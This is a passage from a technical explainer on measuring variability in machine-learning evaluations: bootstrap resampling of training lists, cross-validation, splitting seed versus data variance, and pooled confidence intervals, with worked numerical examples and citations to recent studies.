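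A method that copies the label of the nearest training example will correctly label every validation example that also appears in the training set. If its true accuracy is 80%, its validation accuracy will be about 91%. A hyperparameter search would then favour settings that memorise, and the systems would do worse on the test set for a reason unrelated to the original list.

The easiest remedy is to split the original list into training and validation parts before resampling, then resample each part separately. Another is to tune on the examples that the resample left out, provided the final score comes from a separate test set. Ferrer and colleagues list a closely related common pitfall, which is to split a dataset at random after making extra copies or variants of its examples.

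### Outliers and wrong labels in resamples

Retraining can show how much a method depends on a single outlier, because about 37% of resamples of a long list leave that outlier out. In the toy problem with the outlier at 30, the list has seven values, and 34% of resamples omit the outlier. In nearly all of those, the rule based on class means gets the six original values right again, but it usually makes mistakes when the outlier is present. Its scores therefore vary widely, while those of the rule based on medians vary much less.

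Many bad examples, unlike a single one, make up about the same share of nearly every resample. Suppose 100 of the junk-mail company's 2,000 training messages have wrong labels. Each draw has a 5% chance of picking a mislabeled message, so the number of wrong labels in a resample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7. That standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points of the list, so about 95% of resamples have between 4% and 6% wrong labels. A resample with 10% wrong labels would be about ten standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a resample with none is less than one in 10⁴⁴.

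Retraining on these resamples shows how much it matters which messages have the wrong labels, but very little about what would happen on a much cleaner or dirtier list. In Dietterich's experiment on tree ensembles, boosting beat bagging on the original labels and mostly lost to it once 5% of the labels were wrong. A researcher who had only a list with 5% wrong labels could resample it thousands of times, find bagging ahead, and see no sign that the order would reverse on clean labels.

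Resampling also doesn't remove systematic errors. If annotators usually marked genuine messages from banks as junk, nearly every resample will contain that pattern at about its original strength. When the test labels come from the same annotators, reproducing the mistake raises a system's measured accuracy. Eve and colleagues leave this case to future work, but point out that the score then measures agreement with the labelling process instead of performance on the real task.

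Testing for labeling errors requires new information. A more careful annotator can relabel a random part of the list, and the researcher can then retrain with the corrected labels and compare the results. Deliberately flipping labels shows how the method would respond to a list with more errors. The researcher can also retrain on a list from another source, which may not contain the same errors.

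If several people labelled each example, the researcher can also resample the labels. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), the researchers drew from each medical image's annotations with replacement to produce a new set of labels, rescored and re-ranked the models, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the new labels only for scoring, but the same draws could supply alternative training lists. Retraining on those lists would show how disagreement among annotators affects the result, but would not reveal the effect of a mistake that all of them made.

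### Resampling whole groups

Related examples cause the same problem in a training list as in a test set. Suppose a speech dataset has 50 speakers with 40 clips each. If the researcher resamples single clips, practically every resample will contain all 50 speakers, whereas a newly collected list would have different speakers, so the scores will vary too little. As with a test set, the remedy is to draw 50 speakers with replacement and include all of each speaker's clips, twice if the speaker is drawn twice. Each resample then contains about 32 different speakers.

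Hesterberg's general rule is to resample in the same way that the data were drawn. For passages cut from longer texts, this means resampling documents. For labels, it can mean resampling annotators, which may greatly change how much the share of wrong labels varies. Suppose that five annotators each labelled 400 of the 2,000 messages, and that one of them made all 100 mistakes. Resampling annotators leaves that person out 33% of the time, which gives a list with no wrong labels, and includes them at least twice 26% of the time, which gives a list with 10% or more wrong labels. The standard deviation of the share of wrong labels rises from 0.5 percentage points when resampling messages to about 4.5 when resampling annotators.

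That larger spread is the right one if another user making a new list would hire other people, some of whom might be careless. If the same five people will label everything, the researcher should keep all five and resample the messages within each person's share.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable with few groups. Five annotators allow only 126 different resamples. Hesterberg shows that the bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((g − 1)/g), where g is the number of independent units. It is 1% too small for 50 speakers and 11% too small for five annotators. The same problem appears when a researcher resamples separately within small categories to keep the proportions fixed. Hesterberg describes a British government survey on welfare cheating with two people in each category, where the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small.

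### Other ways to vary the training list

A researcher with no separate test set can score each system on the examples that its resample left out. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this out-of-bootstrap score over a fixed test set. They also prefer it to cross-validation, partly because researchers can change the number of runs and the size of the test sets without changing the length of the training list.

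The out-of-bootstrap score has three drawbacks. First, each run uses different test examples, so the spread in scores reflects variation in both the training list and the test examples. In the three classification tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues examined, the spread roughly matched what the limited number of test examples alone would cause. Second, the left-out examples contain the original list's labelling errors, whereas a researcher can carefully check the labels of a separate test set. Third, if the hyperparameters came from a search on the full list, the left-out examples have already influenced the system.

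An out-of-bootstrap score measures the performance of one retrained system. Random forests use a similar quantity, the out-of-bag error, but as Peng explains, it averages the predictions of all the trees that did not train on a given example, so it measures the performance of the whole ensemble.

Subsampling draws m examples from the list without replacement, with m smaller than n. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* gives two thirds and nine tenths as common choices for the share drawn, with 100 or more repeats. There are no duplicates, so the leak into the validation part disappears. But the spread of the scores depends on m and needs rescaling. For a plain average of m values drawn from a list of n, the variance is

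(s²/m) × (1 − m/n)

where s² is the variance of single values. An average of n new values would have variance s²/n. To convert one to the other, multiply the observed standard deviation by √(m/(n − m)). This factor is 1 when m is half the list, 2 when it is 80% and 3 when it is 90%.

The rescaling factor is only approximate, because a trained system's score is not a plain average of its training examples. It also applies only to list variance. If each system trains on 90% of the list, a researcher who multiplies the whole spread by 3 also triples the part that comes from seeds, which needed no correction. Using half the list avoids the rescaling, but the systems then train on even fewer distinct examples than a bootstrap resample provides.

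Cross-validation also trains without duplicates, but its training lists overlap heavily. With ten folds, any two lists share 89% of their examples. Fresh lists from the source would be best, since they share no examples and keep their full length, but they are expensive to collect. Splitting 2,000 examples into ten separate lists requires no new data, but it measures how the method does with 200 examples. For a list of 2,000, the schemes compare as follows.

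| Scheme | Different examples per run | Share of these in another run's list | Examples used for scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap with a test set | about 1,264 | 63% | separate test set |
| Bootstrap, out-of-bootstrap score | about 1,264 | 63% | about 736 left out |
| Subsample of half | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 left out |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 1,800 | 89% | 200 left out |
| Fresh lists | 2,000 | none | separate test set |

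### What cross-validation estimates

Bates and colleagues proved that cross-validation estimates a method's average error better than it estimates the error of one fitted model. Their proof assumes a least-squares fit, a correct linear model and normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, a fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals. The true error and the score are therefore statistically independent for a fixed set of inputs.

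Strangely, this means that if two datasets have the same inputs but separately drawn outcomes, a cross-validation score from the second estimates the error of the model fitted to the first just as well as a score from the first does. The result also covers bootstrap estimates of prediction error, so neither technique gives an estimate specific to the system the researcher is about to deploy. That is an advantage when the researcher is making a claim about a method.

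Cross-validation scores can still help judge one system. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine a system's own holdout score with the average score over other random splits, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy. The average improves the estimate by adding information about how the method usually performs. In one test on bicycle rental data, with 80 training and 220 validation examples, the combined estimate had a typical error about 6% lower than the better of the two scores alone.

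Intervals are harder to get right than averages. The usual approach treats all the test errors in a cross-validation run as independent, but they are correlated because each example is used for both training and testing. Bates and colleagues tested this approach with 90 observations, 1,000 features and a logistic regression that uses only some of them. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the target. Their remedy, another form of nested cross-validation, repeats cross-validation inside many subsamples to measure how far off its estimates are. It came close to the intended coverage in their experiments, but Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that those experiments used only linear models.

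There is no general formula that would repair the usual interval. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on the errors from one run is unbiased for every source of data. With n examples in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validation score is

Var(CV) = (1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ

Here σ² is the variance of a single test error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds.

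In the proof, an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of three averages: those of the squared errors, the products of errors within folds, and the products of errors between folds. To match the formula, the weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But each average also contains the square of the mean error, which cancels only if the weights add up to 0. So a researcher with one run can't tell whether something about the dataset raised all the errors together or the method has a higher average error. Repeating the procedure with new folds doesn't help, because the dataset is the same.

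The theorem rules out a universal unbiased estimator, but a slightly biased one could still be useful, so the size of the bias matters. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated a regression with 30 inputs and ten folds. On clean data, the contribution of γ was large in small samples and shrank as the sample grew. When 5% of the examples came from a distribution ten times as spread out, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per parameter. With these outliers, the systems still depended on the particular training list at sample sizes where clean data would have made them nearly identical. With independent training and test sets, γ is zero and an unbiased estimator exists.

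Cross-validation is still a good way to use a small dataset, but Eve and colleagues show that researchers tend to stop it too early. They measured how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of many random splits. For ridge regression, a simple linear method, 200 splits matched a test set about five times as large. For regression on random features, a method whose fit varies more, the test set would have to be 15 times as large. On real images and text, 20 splits matched a test set up to about 11 times as large. In every setting they tried, precision was still improving after five splits, the usual stopping point when each split holds out 20% of the examples.

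They approximate the gain from K splits as K/(1 + (K − 1)ω), where ω now measures how much two splits repeat the same information. It is the correlation between two systems' errors on the examples that both splits hold out, multiplied by the share of examples in each test set. If that correlation is 1 and each split holds out 20% of the examples, the predicted gain from 20 splits is 4.2, close to the 4.1 they measured for ridge regression. Systems that make different mistakes have lower values of ω and larger gains.

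This gain applies only to evaluation noise, because Eve and colleagues subtract each system's true performance before measuring the noise. It does not measure how much performance varies between training lists. They also show that rerunning a fixed split with new seeds is no substitute for new splits, because the same test examples keep causing the same errors.

Their comparison of two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, shows why using several training lists instead of one can change a ranking. With 3,000 Yelp reviews for training, XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly. BERT ranked first in 24% of the repetitions when they used a single split, and in 56% when they averaged over 20 splits. But significance tests within one cross-validation run often failed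 to detect real differences between methods, and adding splits did not change that.

### Where the bootstrap fails

The maximum is the standard example of a statistic for which the bootstrap fails. The largest value in a list appears in about 63% of resamples, and the maximum of each of those resamples equals the original maximum. A new list drawn from a continuous source would almost never have the same maximum, and it would often have a larger one, which no resample can have. Hesterberg says that the bootstrap fails altogether here, and that it works poorly in small samples for medians and other statistics that depend on only a few observations. The bootstrap has the same problem with a metric such as the largest error on any test item, and it may have it with a method whose result depends on a few training examples.

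Duplicates can also change how a method behaves. In the toy problem, the vote among the three nearest examples overruled the wrong label at 9. If a resample contains that example at least twice, which happens 26% of the time in a list of six, its copies win the vote and the rule gets 9 wrong. A new list would rarely contain exact duplicates, so the bootstrap makes this rule look less robust than it is. Subsampling avoids the problem because it never draws the same example twice.

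Resampling can leave out rare classes. A class with only two training examples is missing from about 14% of resamples, and systems trained on those resamples cannot learn it. Sampling each class separately keeps the class in, but then the narrowness problem for small categories applies.

Short lists are a more general problem, because the plug-in principle works only if the list resembles its source. If a list of 30 examples contains no outliers, none of its resamples will contain any, and the scores will vary less than they should. Drawing more resamples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. There is little theory to rely on for longer lists. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who compared 13 ways of computing intervals for prediction error, found few general results on the distribution of cross-validation estimates and even fewer for bootstrap estimates.

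## Separating the effect of the seed from the effect of the data

The retraining procedure uses a new seed for every resample, so if one run scores 90.1% and another 88.6%, the gap could come from the data, the seed or both. If seeds cause most of the variation, a user can reduce it by training several times on the same training set and averaging the models' predictions. If the data cause most of it, this helps little, and the user needs more or better examples. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give this as a reason to estimate the two sources of variation separately.

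### What a seed controls

A neural network's seed fixes its initial weights and the order of its training examples, and usually also dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. It may also fix random changes to the examples, such as flipping an image. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, note that the seed has a negligible effect on logistic regression and support vector machines, because their training is deterministic once the list of training examples is fixed. A random forest uses the seed to draw the examples and features for each tree. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the seed also affects what the system experiences. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), the seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random choice of actions.

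Researchers should check which parts of their code the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but did not control how the data was shuffled. All three runs of each configuration therefore used the examples in the same order, and the reported standard deviation leaves out the effect of order.

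The opposite mistake is to use the same seed for training and for splitting the data, so that changing the seed also changes which examples are in the training and test sets. *MGhana-ST* (2026), which covers speech translation for Ghanaian languages, uses two seeds. The seed that splits the recordings stays at 42 and only the training seed varies, so the paper accurately calls the spread in its results "training variance under a fixed partition".

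Fixing every seed doesn't always fix the result, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) trained a spoken language model, which learns from recordings instead of text, eight times with identical settings and seeds. Its accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.15 percentage points depending on the test. When they changed the model's seed, the standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.62 points. The formulas below count the variation that remains with fixed seeds as part of the seed variance.

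### Giving two methods the same seed

Researchers often compare two methods on the same seeds, such as 1, 2 and 3, but a seed that gives one method a good result may not do so for the other. A seed is the starting point for a stream of random-looking numbers, and two methods use the stream differently. If method A has one million weights and method B has two million, the number after the first million may help set the order of the examples in A but set a weight in B. Even if both methods go through the examples in the same order, an order that improves A's result may not improve B's.

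Small differences can also grow during training. In an earlier experiment, changing a single bit of the starting weights made two runs disagree as much as changing every source of randomness. Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

Sharing seeds makes a comparison more precise only if the two methods' scores rise and fall together across seeds. The variance of the difference between them is

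Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the seeds that give A good results are no better than other seeds for B, the covariance between the two methods' results is zero. With a seed variance of 0.2 for each method, the difference between their results then has a variance of 0.4, whether or not they share seeds. Sharing seeds does no harm if the researcher runs many of them and estimates the variance from the differences themselves, as *Memory or a Clock?* does with 30 seeds per architecture. Running each method once with the same seed and treating this as a controlled comparison is misleading. Sharing a resample makes more sense, because both methods then train on the same outliers and wrong labels.

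### Splitting the variance

With one seed per resample, the resample and the seed always change together, so the variance of the scores estimates the sum of the variance due to each. Adding more resamples makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't separate its two parts. We can separate them by using two or more seeds per resample, because runs on the same resample differ only in their seeds.

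Suppose there are a resamples with b seeds each. Write yᵢⱼ for the score from resample i and seed j, ȳᵢ for the mean score of resample i, and ȳ for the mean of all the scores. Seed variance is the average variance within a resample:

Seed variance = (1/a) Σᵢ [Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (b − 1)]

List variance comes from the spread of the resample means, after a correction:

List variance = Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (a − 1) − (seed variance) / b

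The correction is needed because each resample mean averages only b seeds, so the means would differ somewhat by chance even if the list had no effect.

The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for five resamples with two seeds each.

| Resample | First seed | Second seed | Mean | Variance within resample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 0.32 |
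| 3 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 0.50 |

The seed variance is the average of the last column, 0.212. The overall mean is 90.0, and the variance of the five resample means is 0.585. Subtracting half the seed variance from 0.585 leaves a list variance of 0.479. The standard deviations are about 0.46 percentage points for the seed and 0.69 for the list. A single run on a new list would have a variance of 0.479 + 0.212 = 0.691, of which 69% comes from the list.

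The variance across resamples is 0.842 using only the first seed on each resample and 0.472 using only the second. Both figures estimate the sum of the variance due to the seed and the variance due to the data, so a researcher with only one run per resample could not separate the two.

The split also shows how much the common practice of averaging several seeds on one list can reduce the variance. The average score over m seeds has a variance of 0.479 + 0.212/m. Ten seeds reduce the variance only from 0.691 to 0.500, and no number of seeds can bring it below 0.479. Huang, Lam and Zhang prove the same rule for a neural network's prediction on a single input. They later described some assumptions in their paper as too restrictive, but this rule requires only that the seeds be independent.

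Eve and colleagues compared two ways of using 20 training runs, on simulated data with 100 training examples. Averaging over 20 fresh splits of the data gave a standard deviation 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller than averaging over 20 seeds on one split. Part of this reduction came from changing the test examples.

Using several seeds per resample to split the variance makes the estimate of the method's average result less precise. With the variances in the example, the average of ten runs has a variance of 0.585/5 = 0.117 with two seeds on each of five resamples, compared with 0.691/10 = 0.069 with one seed on each of ten resamples. One seed per resample is therefore the better use of ten runs if a researcher only wants to know how well the method does on average.

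### How uncertain the split is with five resamples

Five resamples are too few to estimate either variance well. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the seed variance of 0.212 runs from 0.08 to 1.28. The estimate of list variance is even less certain, because it comes from only five means and subtracts one uncertain number from another. The data are compatible with a list variance anywhere from zero to 25 times the seed variance, or 0% to 96% of the total. A standard test of whether the list has any effect gives a p-value of about 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

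The subtraction can give a negative list variance. This would happen in about half of all experiments of this size if the list had no effect, and in about 6% if the true variances were 0.479 and 0.212. *Memory or a Clock?* follows the common practice of reporting negative estimates as zero. That is sensible for a single estimate, since a variance can't be negative, but it makes the average over many experiments too high. A reported list variance of zero from five resamples is therefore weak evidence that the list has no effect.

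### Initial weights compared with bootstrapped data

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately, using models that are now old. Their five tasks were classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. Bootstrapping the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples.

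The experiment doesn't show that the training list matters more than the seed. The runs with new initial weights all shared one test set, but the bootstrap runs used out-of-bootstrap scores, so their spread includes test noise. A binomial model of that noise treats each test answer as an independent draw with a fixed chance of error. On the three classification tasks, this model accounted for nearly all of the spread, leaving little that could be due to the training list.

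For example, suppose a classifier has 95% accuracy on 1,000 test examples, which gives a binomial variance of 0.475 squared percentage points. Suppose also that bootstrapping the data gives a variance of 0.56 and changing the initial weights gives 0.25. The initial weights then cause less than half as much variance as the bootstrap, as in the study. But after subtracting the 0.475 of test noise, only about 0.085 remains for the training list, about a third of what the initial weights cause. To find out whether the training list or the initial weights matter more, a researcher has to score all the systems on the same test set, as in the nested design.

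### Seed variance on a finite test set

The limited size of a test set affects the seed variance even when every run uses the same test set. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 test images are borderline cases, and that each trained system has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right and gets all the other images right. All systems are equally good, with an accuracy of 95% on new images. But the number of borderline images they get right varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 16, so their test scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points.

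Jordan found something very close to this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained the same network design 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs (passes through the training list), average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so the seeds that scored well on the first half had produced systems that were only slightly better overall.

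A run's errors on different images were also almost independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%.

Jordan proved that, on average over test sets, the variance of test scores is at least as large as the variance of true accuracy. The excess comes from test items that some runs get right and others get wrong. For a test set of n items, this formula gives an unbiased estimate of the true variance:

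True seed variance = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

V is the variance of the test scores across runs, and εᵢ is the probability that a run gets item i wrong. The sum is the variance that independent errors would cause. For the 64-epoch runs, independent errors alone would cause a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the observed 0.149.

The table shows how much difference the correction makes. The last two rows are from Jordan, who trained two sizes of the language model BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

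| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Short training and BERT-large are exceptions, because their seeds produce systems that really differ in quality. Jordan found another exception when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an estimated standard deviation across seeds of 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind, but 0.257 on sketches. A user who expects the data to change therefore can't assume all seeds are about equally good.

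The correction is easy to apply with two seeds per resample. If exactly one of the two systems is right on d of the n test items, the part due to independent errors is d/(2n²). Suppose the invented accuracies came from a test set of 2,000 items, and exactly one system of each pair was right on 200 of them. The formula gives 0.25 in squared percentage points, which is more than the whole seed variance of 0.212, so there would be no evidence that one seed produced a better system than another. Jordan varied only the seed, but the proof doesn't depend on why the systems differ. List variance measured on a single test set is therefore also too high on average.

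A quick check, which needs no item-by-item results, is to compare the standard deviation across seeds with the standard error that the test set gives for one system. If the standard deviation is well above the standard error, the seeds must be producing systems of different quality, because independent errors can't cause more variance than the binomial model gives for a single score.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

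Most recent studies of training variation changed the seed but kept the same examples. When these studies list "data" as a source of variation, they often mean only the order of the examples. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator and separately varied the initial weights, the order of the data, and the random noise added at each training step. It measured the effect on FID, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones overall.

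| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
| --- | --- |
| Order of the examples | 0.221 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| All three | 0.438 |

The variances of the three effects add up to 29% more than the variance in the last row, although the two would be equal if the effects were independent and additive. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that the variances from different sources don't add up to the total. This is probably because any small change can alter the course of training, so each source alone produces much of the variation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report a similar overlap in language models trained on a fixed set of text. Averaging several models reduced their errors, and changing either the initial weights or the data order gave most of that benefit. Varying a seed that isn't passed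 to the shuffling program, as in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, should therefore still reveal a good part of the seed variance.

Yuan and Zobel trained each of nine kinds of model with 100 seeds on up to three text-classification tasks, keeping the training set fixed. The simpler statistical models gave consistent scores. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, varied more, with a standard deviation of F1 above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. Bootstrapping the test set mostly gave a standard deviation of 0.015 or less. The quick check is only rough here because F1 is not a plain average, but independent errors are not a plausible explanation for a fivefold gap. Some of the networks probably failed to train. On the fake-news task, the RoBERTa model's bootstrapped recall was 0.50 with a standard deviation of zero, which is what a two-class classifier gets by giving every item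 the same label. The spread therefore partly measures how often training fails under the chosen settings, and better settings might reduce it considerably.

Failed runs may also explain a result from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek, using three seeds that set the order of the data and the initial values of the added weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. This was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with three runs its 95% interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval assumes the scores are normally distributed, but two similar scores and one much lower score look more like an occasional failure, as the researchers suggest.

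When training has several stages, each stage has its own seed, and the seed researchers usually vary may not matter most. Higuchi and colleagues trained an encoder, which turns speech into a sequence of units, and then trained a language model on those units. They used eight seeds for each stage and kept the training data fixed. The encoder's seed accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance, depending on the test, so anyone who downloads one encoder and retrains only the language model would miss most of the variance. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) applies the same nested design to methods that remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, varying the seed of the original training run and, within each run, the seed of the removal.

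The quick check leads to different conclusions for two of the speech tests. On the test of distinguishing real words from invented ones, the standard deviation across both seeds was 1.00 points, while the test-set interval for a larger model of the same kind implies a standard error of about 0.2, so the runs must have differed in quality. On the test of choosing the right ending for a story, the standard deviation was 1.21 points and the implied standard error was about 1.0, so independent errors could explain much of the spread.

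Two recent studies did change the training examples. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained on three separate batches of data with eight seeds each, in three settings. The choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance in the hardest setting, while the seed accounted for at most 10% in any setting. The paper concludes that reseeding is never the main source of variation.

That conclusion depends on how the paper defines a seed effect. Its model includes only the part of a seed's effect that is consistent across all three batches. If a seed works well with one batch and badly with another, that difference goes into the residual, and there is little reason to expect a seed to work well with every batch. The nested formulas would count both parts as seed variance. Scoring the same system again gave identical results, so the residual contains no scoring noise, and seed variance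 under these formulas would be about 52% of the total in the hardest setting, slightly more than the data's share. Even that split is uncertain, because three batches give a very rough estimate of how much batches vary.

*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.005 from changing the order of the data and 0.012 from changing the data itself. The 0.012 comes from three cross-validation folds, so the test examples changed too, as they did in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments. The standard deviation across folds rose to 0.031 when the examples were ordered another way. The paper takes this as a sign that order and data interact, but two estimates from three values each would differ at least this much by chance about a quarter of the time. Neither study supports a general rule about whether the list or the seed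 matters more.

The amount of training data can also change seed variance, but more data does not always reduce it. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted language models to speech and compared the effect of the seed with that of compression, one of the design choices under study. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training speech, but in only 6 with 960 hours. This drop suggests that the additional data made training more stable, but the standard deviation across seeds had risen by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours. Training for more epochs on the same 460 hours also increased it.

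In the nested design, results may vary more or less across seeds than they would on the full list, because a resample contains only about 63% of the original examples. A researcher can check by running a few seeds on the full list and comparing the variance of their results with the average variance within resamples.

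## Combining lists, seeds and test items into one interval

Splitting the variance shows where the spread in scores comes from, but readers usually want one interval that covers all of it. An interval based on the test set alone can mislead them. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019), which covers diagnostic tests that combine several biological measurements, describes a team that tested its model on 96 independent specimens and found a significant association with survival (p < 0.001). But swapping the training and test sets and repeating the team's procedure produces a different model. The paper argues for an interval that reflects the finite size of both sets.

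### Pooling the scores

Ferrer and colleagues get such an interval by pooling. After training a system on each resample, with a new seed each time, the researcher does the following:

1. Draw bootstrap test sets from the saved outputs of each system, and score the system on every draw.
2. Put the scores of all the systems into one collection.
3. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In the example with five resamples and two seeds each, the average accuracy was 90.0%, the list variance was 0.479 and the seed variance was 0.212, in squared percentage points. Suppose the test set has 2,000 independent items. At 90% accuracy, the test variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000, or 0.45 squared points. The total is

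0.479 + 0.212 + 0.45 = 1.141

This gives a standard deviation of 1.07 points and a rough 95% interval of 90.0 ± 2.1, or 87.9 to 92.1. Bootstrapping the test set alone would have given ± 1.3.

Pooling the scores of these ten systems gives an interval of about 88.0 to 91.8. This is slightly narrower than the ± 2.1 interval because a few scores always lie closer to their own average than to the average of all possible runs. A standard correction for having only five resamples widens the ± 2.1 to about ± 2.3.

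Some studies retrain on resamples without pooling the results. *LABOR-LLM* (2024), which applies language models to people's job histories, uses one bootstrap for the training set and a separate one for the test set. *Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets* (2023) retrains particle-physics classifiers on ten bootstrap datasets but scores them all on the original test data. In the example above, keeping the test set fixed would give ± 1.6. The jet study also repeats the procedure for one network with a new set of bootstrap datasets, which is a good way to check how much the estimated spread depends on the draws.

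### What the pooled interval describes

The pooled interval estimates where the measured score of one further run would fall if that run were trained on a new list with a new seed and tested on a new test set of the same size. It suits a reader who plans to train the method once. More retraining makes the endpoints more reliable but doesn't narrow the interval, because the number of runs doesn't change how much single runs vary.

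Ten retrainings, each on its own resample and with 1,000 test draws, give 10,000 pooled scores, but these come from only ten training lists and one test set. Dividing the standard deviation of 1.07 by √10,000 therefore gives a standard error of 0.01 points, which is far too small. The five-by-two design has only five lists. Extra test draws make the percentiles smoother but add no information about training.

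### Counting the same variation twice

Pooling also makes the interval somewhat too wide because it counts the effect of borderline test items twice. Some runs get these items right and others get them wrong, which inflates the variance between runs, as Jordan showed for seeds. The test variance of 0.45, which comes from bootstrapping the test set, includes their effect too, because it covers every kind of error.

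If, as before, exactly one system of each pair is right on 200 of the 2,000 items, borderline items account for 0.25 of the 0.45, and items that are hard for every system account for the other 0.20. Counting the 0.25 only once lowers the total from 1.141 to 0.891 and narrows the interval from ± 2.1 to ± 1.9. The amount counted twice is probably larger than 0.25, because systems trained on different resamples should disagree at least as often as systems trained on the same one.

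Statisticians call this effect of particular runs on particular items an interaction. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out what happens to it when a researcher resamples the rows and the columns of a table separately. Let the table have one row for each of R systems and one column for each of C test items, with a 1 in each cell for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the average over the whole table is

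σ²(systems)/R + σ²(items)/C + σ²(interaction)/(RC)

When R and C are large, resampling rows and columns gives about the same result, except that the last term is three times as large as it should be. Resampling the rows adds the interaction once, resampling the columns adds it again, and doing both together adds it a third time. The pooled interval, which describes single runs instead of their average, includes it twice.

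McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gets this exactly right. Owen considers subtracting the excess, but the corrected variance can be negative, and a slightly wide interval may be preferable. Treating every cell as an independent observation is much worse. In the Netflix data that Owen analysed, with customers as rows and films as columns, it would understate the customers' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 646 and the films' contribution by a factor of about 56,200. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the row-and-column approach to more than two factors, so a researcher could include annotators as well as systems and items.

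### An interval for the average

Estimating how well a method does on average requires a different calculation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the language model BERT 25 times on the same text, changing the initial weights and the order of the examples. Their *multi-bootstrap* draws 25 of these models with replacement, draws a test set with replacement, and averages the drawn models' scores on the drawn items. Each repetition produces one average, so the interval narrows as the number of models grows. *The MultiBERTs* proves that the interval becomes accurate with many seeds and many test items.

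Their main example shows why both need resampling. They compared two methods for reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Bias, measured as a correlation over 60 occupations, averaged 0.256 for one method and 0.192 for the other.

| What they resampled | p-value for the difference |
| --- | --- |
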